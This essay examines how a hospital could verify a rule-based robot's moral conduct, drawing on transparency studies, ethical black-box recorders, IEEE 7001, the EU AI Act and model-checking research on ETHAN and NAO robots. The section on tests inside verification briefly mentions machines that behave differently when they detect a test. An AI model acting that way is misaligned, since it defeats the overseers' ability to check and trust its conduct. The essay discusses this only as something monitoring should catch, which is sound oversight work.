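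"Stricter" can also mean either requiring better conduct or requiring more proof of the same conduct. A hospital might require the robot to abandon fewer patients than nurses do, or it might accept the same failure rate but require more proof that the robot achieves it. Estrada's driverless vehicles are an example of requiring better conduct, whereas the dispute about verification is mainly about proof.

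### A double standard about transparency

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that people may be holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Psychologists have good evidence that human decisions are often opaque, even to the people who make them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Similarly, a nurse who says she stopped because the child was bleeding is probably right, but she has no special way to check.

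Zerilli and colleagues concluded that machines should explain themselves as people do to one another, in terms of reasons and aims, and that such explanations are preferable to descriptions of a system's internal architecture. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to trace every number inside a robot before allowing it to operate. It is a weaker reply to Arnold and Scheutz's demand for explicit norms, because hospitals already ask nurses for something comparable. Nurses follow written protocols, record what they did and why, and have to answer questions if a patient is seriously harmed.

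A nurse cannot prove that she acted because of the protocol rather than out of habit or tiredness. The hospital accepts this uncertainty for some tasks, but many hospitals require a second nurse to witness the removal of morphine from the cabinet because they are unwilling to rely on one person's word when the stakes are high. The inability to verify people's reasons is therefore a reason for extra checks on people as well as a reason to be lenient with machines. Whether the hospital should accept the same uncertainty about the robot depends on what else it knows about nurses and robots.

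### Biology, sanctions, copies and access

Nurses share a biology and, broadly, an upbringing with the people who judge them. Before a hospital interviews a nurse, it already knows a great deal about how humans behave. For example, people recognize children in poor light, dislike the sound of crying, and perform worse when tired. A few observations of a particular nurse add to this knowledge, but the hospital has much less to build on when it observes a new robot.

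This can justify different treatment even when the evidence counts equally. Say that the hospital begins 99 per cent confident that a qualified nurse will reliably stop for an injured child, and 50 per cent confident that the robot will. Anyone who is not reliable stops four times out of five. Both then stop in ten staged emergencies out of ten. This result multiplies the odds that each is reliable by the same amount:

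(1 / 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3.

The hospital's confidence in the nurse rises to about 99.9 per cent, but its confidence in the robot rises to only about 90 per cent. The robot would have to stop in 21 more emergencies to reach the same level.

So the missing background justifies longer and more varied testing. It does not by itself justify a demand to inspect the robot's inner workings, and it matters less as the hospital gains experience with that kind of robot. It is also a partial reply to Moor, because the theory that explains other people's behavior by their thoughts has been tested on humans for a very long time, whereas a machine trained on human writing might produce the same sentences for other reasons. The argument needs care, however, because people also differ in their brains and upbringing. A hospital that made a nurse with an unusual childhood undergo three times as many tests would be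 discriminating against her.

A second difference is that the threat of punishment can deter a nurse. She knows that if she abandons a child she may lose her job and her license, and may go to prison, so the hospital has some reason to expect her to behave well when no one is watching. Switching the robot off would not deter it unless its designers had given it something to lose. This difference justifies sanctioning someone else, for example by making the manufacturer liable, and keeping records good enough to show who was at fault. Liability gives the manufacturer a reason to inspect the robot, but the difference does not show that the public must be able to inspect it too.

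Sanctions bear more directly on agency. If a moral agent is one that others can appropriately hold responsible, a machine for which punishment and blame mean nothing may not qualify. But fear of punishment is not a very moral motive. Nobody would admire the robot that stopped for the child because it estimated the damages, since it was responding to a sanction.

A different problem is that copies of a machine share its defects. Suppose a thousand hospitals each employ one nurse for a certain task, and each nurse independently has a 1 per cent chance of some dangerous bad habit. About ten hospitals will have a problem, and the chance that more than thirty will is less than one in a million. If the hospitals instead use a thousand copies of one robot, whose software has a 1 per cent chance of an equally dangerous defect, the average is still ten hospitals, but there is a 1 per cent chance that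 all thousand will have the problem, possibly on the same night.

A regulator who cares about avoiding disasters, not only about the average, may therefore require a lower chance of a defect in the robot's software than in any one nurse. It may also require hospitals to introduce the robots gradually, buy from more than one supplier, and have a way to stop every copy at once. Copying also makes a stricter standard easier to afford. A hospital has to interview each nurse separately, but one thorough examination of the software covers every copy, so a thousand hospitals can share the cost. None of this affects whether the robot is a moral agent, just as having identical twins would not make a good person less good.

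Only the last difference directly supports a demand for transparency. The nurse cannot make her brain readable, and nobody designed it, whereas the robot's designers chose how it would work. If they could have let an engineer trace its decisions without making patients' care much worse, they need a reason for not having done so. Requiring this of a manufacturer is not hypocritical, even though it would be impossible for a nurse.

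How much transparency to require of a machine depends on how much worse the requirement makes it at its task. If a robot whose reasoning people can inspect is worse at noticing injured children, requiring one will harm patients, and hospitals already give medicines whose mechanism nobody knows. The designers of a language model may not have been able to make its reasoning inspectable, but the hospital can still ask why they used one for this task, and whether a simpler system could make the most important decisions.

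Access to a robot's internal workings again raises the question of agency. Nobody objects on the robot's behalf when an engineer reads its logs, although most people would object to an employer who could read a nurse's thoughts. This difference is easy to justify while the robot is a tool. Estrada argues for extending some rights to service robots in public spaces without claiming that they are persons. If a machine turned out to be a moral agent with interests of its own, the hospital might need its consent, or a very good reason, before examining its internal workings.

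## What the verification standard demands

A hospital that asks for access to its robot's reasoning has to say what would satisfy it. The manufacturer could hand over ten million lines of code, or install a voice that explains everything the robot does in fluent English, and the ward might still not know how the robot will behave when it meets the injured child. Arnold and Scheutz want explicit norms and accountable reasoning that reliably predicts conduct, and that demand breaks down into four conditions:

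1. People outside the design team can inspect the norms that the robot applies and its reasons for each decision.
2. Identified people answer for the norms, for the software and for the decision to use the robot on the ward.
3. The norms and reasons predict what the robot will do across a stated range of conditions, including "what if" cases that have never occurred.
4. The robot carries out the action that it has chosen.

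The conditions overlap, but each can expose a problem the others miss. A robot that runs on free software might follow its published rules exactly, yet abandon a patient and leave the ward with nobody to call. A robot with worn brakes may choose to stop but keep rolling, and an engineer who checks only its choices will find nothing wrong.

Prediction is the hardest condition to fake, provided someone measures it properly. Imagine that an engineer reads the robot's rules and writes down, before 100 staged emergencies, what it will do in each. The robot stops in 90 of them. Somebody who had read nothing and guessed "stops" every time would also have been right 90 times, so a score of 90 would be worthless. If she is right 97 times, reading the rules has removed seven of the ten errors in the lazy guess:

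(97 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 0.7.

The hospital should look most closely at the ten emergencies in which the robot didn't stop, because they show whether anyone understood when it would fail to stop.

A manufacturer might promise accurate predictions only under "stated conditions" such as lit corridors, a clean camera and a working wireless connection. A narrow promise is easier to keep, but the ward has to check that it covers the corridors the robot will use, at the hours it will use them.

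### From the camera to the wheels

The robot turns a corner with its patient and comes upon the child. Four steps connect the image in its camera to the movement of its wheels, and an inspector needs something different from each.

| Step | What happens in the corridor | What an inspector needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Software turns a camera image into "child, probably hurt, no staff nearby" | The image, the labels, how certain the software was, and how certain it has to be before the robot acts on a label |
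| Assessment | The robot applies its norms, such as the priority of a bleeding wound over pain | The norms in force, which of them apply here, and how the robot ranks them when they conflict |
| Decision | The robot compares carrying on, stopping, and stopping with a call for help, and picks the last | The options, the choice, the reason for it, and which facts would have changed it |
| Action | The robot sends a command to its brakes and a message to the nurses' station | The command, the measured movement of the wheels, and confirmation that the message arrived |

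If the robot rolls past the child, this record shows where the failure began. The software may have labelled her a bag of laundry, or it may have recognized her but followed norms that put finishing the escort first, or the robot may have decided to stop but the brakes did not respond. All three failures look the same to a nurse in the corridor, but different people answer for them: the supplier of the camera software, whoever approved the norms, and the maintenance department. Without inspection, the hospital could have a full list of responsible people and still not know which of them to ask.

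Inspection is usually weakest at the first step, because the camera software is likely to be a neural network, and its labels do not show how it arrived at them. The hospital can still measure how often the labels are right on its own wards, at night, and with children in wheelchairs. The engineer can then predict that the robot will stop if the software reports a hurt child and no staff, and that the software will correctly report such a child in, say, 98 cases out of 100. The robot is still not fully transparent, but the ward knows which part of it to worry about.

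### Proof, validation, explanation and logging

Manufacturers may present any of these four things as verification in Arnold and Scheutz's sense. Each helps, but none is enough by itself.

A formal proof can establish that the decision rules require the robot to stop whenever a child is hurt and no staff are present. The proof covers a model of the software, so it does not rule out a dirty lens or worn brakes, and it does not give the ward anyone to hold to account. The standard does not always require a formal proof. An engineer who checks eight combinations of facts by hand has good grounds for predicting what the robot will do.

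Validation remains a separate task. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) sum it up as the question "is this the right system?" in *IEEE P7001*, their paper on a transparency standard they helped to draft. The robot whose first rule is to finish every escort could meet all four conditions above. The rule is public, a named manager approved it, everybody can predict that the robot will roll past the child, and it does. Meeting the conditions therefore cannot show that a machine's moral performance is good. It shows people exactly what they would be approving, but they still have to decide whether to approve it.

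An explanation after the fact gives a reason for one past action, while a log records what happened. Winfield and colleagues report that the standard's drafters debated whether people needed an explanation as well as a log. A log may be too raw for most people to understand. A system-generated explanation is easier to follow, but it is an interpretation and can introduce errors or bias. The hospital can check the explanation against the log. If the robot's explanation is that it stopped for the child, the log should show that its software detected her before it braked.

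### A fluent explainer and an unexplained drug

Suppose the manufacturer adds a second program that watches a video of what the robot has just done and writes the reason a caring nurse might have given. When the robot stops, the program writes that the child was bleeding. When the robot rolls past, the program writes that the patient was in pain and a nurse was on her way. Both explanations sound sensible, but the program cannot write either until it has seen the action, so nobody can use it to predict what the robot will do next. Staff who studied a thousand of its explanations might predict no better than the person who always guesses "stops".

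Such a program could do more harm than one that gives no explanations. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. Language models that write out their reasoning before they act pose a harder problem, because their reasons at least come before the action.

Aspirin is the opposite case. Doctors prescribed it for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, as the philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). It still met the conditions other than inspection reasonably well, because doctors could predict fairly reliably what a tablet would do for a headache, and the company and the prescribing doctor answered for the results.

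A ward would do better with a robot that, like aspirin, has a good record than with one that explains itself fluently. But a good record may not extend to new cases. Doctors used aspirin successfully in adults for decades without learning that it could, on rare occasions, contribute to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness of the brain and liver, in children recovering from viral infections. The discovery of aspirin's main mechanism in the 1970s did not reveal the risk either, so understanding how something works does not guarantee that we can predict its effects. Unlike a child's liver, however, the robot runs on rules that people wrote, and an engineer can apply those rules to a case that nobody has met.

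### Tests inside verification

Several ordinary engineering measures would help the hospital check the four conditions. The first is to use components that test themselves. Before each shift, the hospital robot could point its camera at a card of known pictures and check that its software labels them correctly. The motor controller could compare the turn it commanded with the turn the wheels made. A robot that failed either check would stay at its charging station.

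The hospital also needs integration tests, which run the whole system together, because parts that work separately can fail in combination. The camera software might take a second and a half to recognize a child, which is acceptable in a laboratory. At walking speed, though, the robot has by then rolled about two meters further, the child is out of view, and the decision software deletes her from its list of people nearby. Small error rates also add up. If each of the four steps from perception to action goes right 99 per cent of the time, and failures at one step are independent of failures at the others, the whole chain goes right

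0.99⁴ ≈ 96%

of the time. The robot would then mishandle about one emergency in 25, although every step had met a 99 per cent standard.

The hospital should also require a recording that operators cannot switch off. If they could pause it, the gaps would tend to fall in the hours investigators most wanted to see. Continuous recording also lets engineers keep scoring their predictions during ordinary shifts, which helps them catch machines that behave differently when they detect a test.

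Tests of outputs remain useful as part of verification, but they do not replace it. The hospital can stage the same emergencies it would stage for a moral Turing test. Engineers write down beforehand what they predict the robot will do, then compare its conduct with those predictions instead of with a nurse's conduct.

| | The robot acts well | The robot acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | Keep using it | Change the norms |
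| Not as predicted | Find out why before relying on it | Withdraw it and trace the fault |

Judges in an imitation test would treat both cases in the middle column alike. If the robot stopped and comforted the child when the rules implied that it would carry on, the judges would be delighted, but the engineer would worry because she would no longer know why the robot stops for anyone.

### Records and the people who answer for them

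In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal status. They considered the recorder critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore essential to establishing who was responsible.

Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented a first draft of an open standard for the recorder. Data flows only from robot to recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behavior. One field stores the movement that the software commanded a motor to make and another stores the movement that took place, so the two can be compared, as the fourth condition requires. Another field can hold a decision and the reason for it. In the draft's example,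 a wheeled robot turns left and the recorder stores "obstacle detected". The recorder must also hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot.

The draft requires each record of the robot's operation to contain the time and some housekeeping data, but the decision, the reason, the camera images and the motor positions are all optional. A recorder could therefore comply without storing anything about why the robot passed the child. Each record also carries a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. The checksum would reveal accidental damage, but not tampering by someone who altered a record and recalculated the code.

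The recorder's memory is also limited, and once it is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records. The draft's example stores a camera image of about 300 kilobytes every ten seconds, or roughly 2.65 gigabytes a day. A recorder with 16 gigabytes of memory would keep about six days of images, so the pictures would be gone if the child's parents complained after two weeks.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle et al., 2020) shows how investigators could use such a record. In its fictional case, an elderly woman called Rose slips off a chair in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to her flat's sensor hub. It also shows faulty sensor readings, which the investigators trace to a cleaner who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week. The robot had detected the lost connection and asked for help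 aloud, but Rose probably did not understand the problem.

The investigators check each suspected cause by asking whether the outcome would have been different without it. For instance, Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped because its signal also went through the hub.

Without the recorder, it would have been easy to blame Rose for her forgetfulness. Winfield and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zones" for arrangements in which human operators take the blame for errors they did not fully control. A hospital could create one by naming whichever nurse is on shift as the person responsible for the robot. The nurse cannot rewrite the norms or replace the camera, so she cannot be accountable for either.

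Aviation accident investigators keep their work separate from blame. Nobody may use the information they gather in a major investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, which encourages people to speak openly. This separation seems to conflict with the hope of using a robot's recorder to establish responsibility. The conflict is manageable if taking responsibility means explaining what went wrong and correcting it, with punishment left to a separate inquiry. If an engineer admits to investigators that she wrote a bad rule, her admission should not be used to discipline her, although a court might still obtain the robot's log.

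### IEEE 7001 and the AI Act

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, turned transparency into something that assessors can grade. IEEE (2022) published the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March of that year. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, simple data recorders in driverless cars had shown investigators what went wrong but not why. The standard sets separate levels for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues summarize the draft's levels for robots, including these two sets:

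| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
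| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualizing the log |

The fourth level for users fits the third condition of the verification standard very well. A nurse could ask the robot what it would do if it met a hurt child with no staff nearby, then stage the situation to check whether its answer was correct. In 2021, the drafters considered this function beyond the state of the art in robotics.

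A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply claiming compliance would be misleading, and want manufacturers to state the level for each group. They also show how to choose the levels, using a fictional company that makes a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. The company considers level 3 enough for accident investigators because the robot has few behaviors and does not learn. An escort robot that weighs a child's injury against a patient's pain would need level 4. The company also decides to keep personal data out of its robot's log. The escort robot's log could hardly leave such data out, since the picture of the child is the best evidence of whether the software should have recognized her.

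For the wider public, the first level requires that a robot be designed so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything but a machine, and that it identify itself at the start of an interaction. A robot that met this requirement would immediately fail the conversational moral Turing test, because it would reveal that it is a machine.

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, whereas the European Union's AI Act has the force of law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, "high-risk" systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I, which covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* gives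 2 December 2027 as the date from which providers of Annex III systems must also keep their logs.

These dates are later than the original Act's, which were in August 2026 and August 2027. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. Article 13, the Act's main transparency duty for high-risk systems, requires providers to design these systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Articles 12 and 13 among the duties the Commission proposed to postpone, and the final law postponed the high-risk duties together.

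Neither article requires as much as Arnold and Scheutz do. Article 12 is about recording events, not reasons, and Article 13 is about interpreting outputs. A provider could satisfy both without showing that any account of the system's reasons predicts its conduct. A hospital that wanted such predictions would have to require them in its contract.

### Scale and control

The conditions may be reasonable for a robot with four rules but hopeless for one that has to work throughout a hospital. Charisi and colleagues support part of this complaint. Designers can verify a machine that has explicit ethical rules before anyone uses it, but such methods work best in limited domains where the designers can predict the context. Model checking, in which software searches every state of a model, can handle larger domains, but there is still a limit to how large they can be.

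van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, suggest restricting where people use unpredictable machines. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, may have no idea what move it will make next, but this is harmless because all it can do is play Go. They also point out that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do.

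Similarly, the ward could confine its robot to two corridors and have it stop and call a nurse whenever it sees anyone on the floor. The robot would no longer weigh injuries against pain, and an engineer could check its rules in an afternoon. This works only if a nurse is free to come, which was the original problem. Restricting the robot makes it easier to verify, but the hospital has to employ more people to handle the situations the robot can't.

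The third condition asks only for predictions within stated limits, which forces designers to say what they do not control. This answers a more philosophical complaint, that verification is a fantasy of full control in which designers write down some norms, prove a few things about them, and persuade themselves that they have mastered a machine that will operate among unpredictable people. The complaint is fair if designers promise that the robot will always behave well.

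The designers of Rose's robot, for example, should have listed its connection to the hub as a condition, because its ability to detect a fall depended partly on that connection. The robot detected that the connection had failed and alerted Rose, who could do nothing about it. Winfield and colleagues have their investigators recommend that it alert a maintenance engineer over a backup link instead. But few designers would have thought to list "nobody cleans the sensors with disinfectant" as a condition. Some conditions are discovered only after something goes wrong, so a statement of limits has to change as the records come in.

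### Kindness that nobody planned

A nurse on her way to a meeting sees an old man crying and misses the meeting to sit and hold his hand. No protocol told her to. If a robot did the same, an engineer applying the verification standard would count it as a failed prediction and might take the robot out of service. A standard that treats unexpected kindness as a fault seems to leave out something important about morality.

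The answer depends partly on how detailed the predictions are. The nurse's friends could not have predicted that she would sit with that man on that afternoon, but they may well have known that she stops for people in distress. Similarly, the hospital could give its robot a norm to comfort a distressed patient when nothing more urgent is waiting. It could then predict that the robot would offer comfort in those circumstances, but not exactly what it would say or do.

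The verification standard doesn't cover moral insight, where someone sees that an accepted norm is wrong. A robot verified to follow the medical norms of 1950 would have reliably hidden cancer diagnoses from patients until people changed the norms. Designers could let the robot flag cases in which its norms seem to have bad results, and leave people to revise the norms. That would be slower than having the robot act on the insight itself, and some patients would suffer in the meantime.

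The case for accepting this loss is that nobody can tell in advance whether an unforeseen act will be kind or cruel. A hospital that lets its robot override the norms whenever that seems best will get some of both, and if a thousand hospitals use copies of the same robot, the same mistake may occur in all of them. The case is weaker where mistakes do little harm, as with a robot's choice of joke for a bored patient, which nobody needs to verify.

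### Whose norms

The standard requires designers to make the norms explicit, but people disagree about what the norms should be. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's argument that the attempt to build moral machines is moot because universal agreement on an ethical theory to program is impossible.

A hospital does not need universal agreement on the rules its robot follows. A utilitarian and a Kantian on the staff can read the same rule about leaving a patient, correctly predict what the robot will do, and still disagree about whether it should. Hospitals already adopt protocols on resuscitation and scarce beds despite such disagreements, usually through a committee whose members know they may lose the vote. An opaque robot's action also favors one side, since it will either stay with the patient or go to the child, but the members who would have objected may never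 find out that there was a decision to vote on.

People who agree on a rule's wording may still disagree about what it requires. As Charisi and colleagues observe, programmers can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. Everyone on the committee may support a rule that the robot must not leave a patient "in distress". Somebody then has to define distress as something a sensor can measure, such as a heart rate above 110 or a cry above a certain volume, and a patient who suffers without meeting that definition gets no help. The committee should therefore review the measurements and thresholds as well as the wording of the rule.

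Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the word "moral". They argue that builders who only want machines that don't injure people should call them safe, because ethics also concerns rights, freedoms and competing ideas of a good life. A hospital could verify some of these wider norms, for example that the robot never claims to be human or that it tells a patient why it has stopped.

### Useful systems that nobody can explain

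London's main argument in 2019 was that medicine should not put explanation ahead of accuracy. Doctors' knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and plausible theories about why a treatment should work have often proved wrong. In such areas, he argued, showing by careful testing that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it produces its results. Preferring a less accurate system because people can understand it may harm patients.

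The hospital might face this choice with the software for its robot's thermal camera. Suppose a readable rule based on skin temperature catches 80 fevers out of 100, while an opaque network catches 92 with no more false alarms. If the hospital insisted on the readable rule, it would miss 12 more of every 100 feverish patients, and it would be hard to tell their families that transparency was worth it.

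London's argument is strongest where someone can check the answers. A hospital can use a thermometer to check whether a patient had a fever, so it can run a trial of the network, repeat it on each new ward, and watch for a decline. No instrument can measure whether the robot should have left a patient in pain to help a child. A trial of those decisions would have to rely on judges' ratings, which are a poor guide to which answer is right.

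The hospital could therefore accept the opaque network for detecting fevers and still insist on explicit norms for how the robot responds to them. This compromise works only if the design separates the two jobs. If a single network takes in the camera image and directly controls the wheels, the hospital cannot identify any part of it as the norm that determines who has to wait.

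## Proving the conduct of a rule-based machine

If the robot's norms are kept separate from the code for its camera, an engineer can have a computer work out what they lead to in every situation the software can represent. The most common method is model checking. The engineer supplies a model, which lists the states the system can be in and how it moves between them, and a property, which is a specification written in formal logic. A program called a model checker then searches every possible run of the model for one that breaks the property. If it completes the search without finding one, it has proved the property for that model. If it finds one, it prints the run as a counterexample, so the engineer can see how the violation happens.

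### Sixteen states

Suppose four yes-or-no facts describe the corridor, and none of them changes during the emergency: whether the patient needs an escort (p), whether there is an injured child (c), whether staff are attending (s) and whether the robot's radio works (r). These facts can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The robot follows the rule "if c and not s, radio for help and carry on", and the hospital wants this property:

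G((c ∧ ¬s) → F h)

G means "at every point in the run", F means "now or at some later point", and h stands for "help knows about the child". In words, whenever an injured child is unattended, somebody who can help eventually hears about it. The checker tries all 16 starting states:

| Starting state | Number of states | What happens | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injured child | 8 | The rule does not apply | Holds |
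| Injured child, staff attending | 4 | The rule does not apply | Holds |
| Injured child, no staff, radio works | 2 | The robot radios and help hears | Holds |
| Injured child, no staff, radio dead | 2 | The robot radios, nobody hears, and it carries on | Fails |

The two failures differ only in whether the patient needs an escort. For each, the checker prints a run in which the robot makes its call and rolls on, but h never becomes true.

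Testing could easily miss this. If the engineer tries ten states at random, all equally likely, each test has a 14 in 16 chance of avoiding both bad states, so the chance that all ten avoid them is

(14/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

If k of N states are faulty, n random tests miss all of them with probability (1 − k/N)ⁿ. Four yes-or-no facts give 16 states. If two are faulty, a tester needs 23 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting one, which is more than the number of states because random tests can repeat a state. With twenty facts and still only two faulty states, she would need about 1.6 million. Tests drawn from ordinary shifts would do worse, since the faulty states combine an unattended injury with a dead radio, and the two rarely coincide.

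The engineer changes the rule to "if c and not s, radio for help; if the radio is dead, go to the nurses' station, with the patient if there is one, and report the child there". The checker now finds no failures, but only because the model assumes somebody is at the station. If she adds a fifth fact, whether the station is staffed, the model has 32 states and the property again fails in two of them. She could keep adding facts and repairs, but at some point she has to stop and have the hospital guarantee the rest, for example by promising never to leave the station empty.

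### An aircraft that has to land

In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied model checking to a machine that ranks ethical principles. Their program, ETHAN, chooses between courses of action for an uncrewed aircraft. It is a "beliefs, desires, intentions" agent. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, which may be false; its desires are long-term goals; and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Its rules specify what it does when it has certain beliefs and goals.

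ETHAN assumes that the aircraft's normal operation is already ethical, as Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, explain. It has to choose only in exceptional circumstances, when a separate planner proposes several plans, each with labels for the ethical principles it would violate. For an emergency landing, the most serious principle is not to harm people, followed by not harming animals, not damaging the aircraft and not damaging property. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, list four possible landing sites:

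| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

A 2021 talk by Dennis, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, sets out how the agent compares plans. A plan that violates a principle is worse than one that violates none. If both plans violate something, the agent ignores the violations they share and compares the most serious remaining violation in each. If those are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. In another of her cases, the aircraft can turn left, damaging itself and airport equipment; turn right, damaging itself and risking a collision with people; or continue, risking a collision with a crewed aircraft. Both turns damage the aircraft, so the agent ignores that damage when comparing them.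 It turns left because the other two options put people at risk.

The main property was that the agent picks a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse. To check this, the model checker only has to supply the agent with beliefs, without simulating the air or the ground. Dennis gives a simple example with two rules, "if you believe there is an obstacle, stop" and "if you believe there is a path, follow it". There are four possible combinations of beliefs, and the checker runs the agent with each to see whether it always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle. With a longer program, the checker runs the agent until the agent needs a piece of information, supplies one possible answer and lets the agent finish. It then returns to that point and repeats this with each of the other possible answers.

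The team varied the aircraft's information in three ways:

| What the checker varied | What it checked |
|---|---|
| Which principles each unnamed plan violated, in all combinations | The agent always picks the least unethical plan |
| Which of a fixed set of plans were available | The aircraft lands on a road only if there is no field to land in |
| Whether the plans in a fixed set succeeded | The agent still picks the least unethical plan |

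The agent satisfied the properties. The first check is the most general, because it shows that the program applies the ranking correctly whatever the plans are. With four principles, a plan can have any of 16 sets of labels, so three plans can have 4,096 combinations, too many to go through by hand. The second check is closer to validation, since it tests whether the ranking leads to the landings people want.

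A correct program can still make crude ethical distinctions. This ranking places the road and the field under the power lines equally, although a pilot might have good reasons to prefer one. It also ignores how many people could be harmed and how likely the harm is. Landing on one person violates the same principle as landing on fifty, and a slight risk of harm counts the same as a near certainty. The designers could add principles to separate these cases, but each new principle doubles the number of possible label sets for every plan.

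### Two robots in an arena

ETHAN was a hypothetical system in a special-purpose language. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) moved to real robots and to Python, a language common in robotics. They put two small humanoid NAO robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 meters with one "dangerous" object and one safe one. The first robot stood in for a human who doesn't know which object is dangerous, while the second ran the ethical software.

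Bremner and colleagues used the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction as a test code. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. They didn't recommend these laws for real robots, but the laws are well known and have a clear order of priority.

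About once a second, the robot simulated where each of its options would leave both robots. If every option left the "human" too close to danger, a planner added three points at which the robot could cut across the human's path. A decision module then compared the options, first by danger to the human, then by obedience, and finally by danger to the robot. A recorder of the kind Winfield and Jirotka had proposed stored the beliefs, the scores and the rule that produced each choice.

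The robot followed the priorities. It went to the safe object when its own goal was the dangerous one, but went to the dangerous object when the human ordered it to. When the human walked towards danger, the robot intercepted the human, even if it had been ordered elsewhere, and then carried out the order. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial of each kind. The rescues also depended on the robot standing in for the human, which stopped automatically whenever the other robot came within half a meter, whereas a real person might have walked around it.

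The trials covered a few situations, so the team also used model checking on the decision module. The table gives the three properties, in words, with the time each proof took on a desktop computer:

| Property | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| The robot picks an option that endangers the human only if the other would endanger them more | 43 seconds | 64 hours |
| It picks an option further from its ordered goal only if the other would put the human in more danger | 48 seconds | 73 hours |
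| It picks an option more dangerous to itself only if the other would leave it further from its goal or the human in more danger | 52 seconds | 76 hours |

### The number of states

Adding a third option increased the model from 1,192 states to 1,708,076, making it about 1,400 times larger. It grew this much because the robot compares options in pairs. For each law, the first option in a pair can be better, worse or no different, so one pair has 3³ = 27 patterns of results under three laws. Three options make three pairs and 27³ = 19,683 patterns. Four options make six pairs and about 387 million patterns. A faster computer would help, but adding more options would soon make the model too large again.

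Even the figures for three options depend on extra assumptions. Bremner and colleagues first had the checker try every combination of results and gave up after a week. Another check, that the robot eventually picks some option, failed quickly. The checker had found cases in which the first option was better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, so no option was best and the robot picked none. Real distances cannot form such a cycle, so the team excluded such cycles from the check. This made the search smaller, and the property then held. They argued informally for the assumption and pointed to a way to monitor such assumptions while a robot is working, so that it can react if it leaves the conditions the proof covers.

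They also considered three options enough to check, because the planner adds three when the human is in danger. In their own trials, however, the robot compared five options in that situation, two objects and three interception points. An engineer could probably argue on paper that a comparison that never goes in circles works for five options as it does for three, but the checker had not shown this for the cases in which somebody needs rescuing.

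Verification also has a theoretical limit. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) proves that no general procedure can decide, for every agent whose actions depend on its whole history, whether the agent obeys a given non-trivial set of rules. The paper calls this result unsurprising because computer scientists have long known that no program can answer such questions about all other programs.

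The hospital can answer this objection by choosing a robot with a finite number of states, which makes a complete search possible in principle, and few enough states for the search to finish. The objection would be serious if the hospital had to verify any robot that a manufacturer sent it. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends designing machines for verification, with their high-level decisions in rule-based components that a checker can handle. The hospital has to accept a simpler robot in return.

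### Beliefs and the world

Suppose the repaired hospital robot has a camera that misses one injured child in 20. The proof still holds, because what the checker established is that whenever the robot *believes* there is an unattended injured child, help eventually hears. When the camera misses the child, the robot has no such belief and the rule doesn't apply. In the world, help hears about at most 95 unattended children in 100. Over 20 such emergencies, the chance that the robot misses at least one child is

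1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

if the misses are independent. If the camera mostly fails in dim light, they will be concentrated on the night shift.

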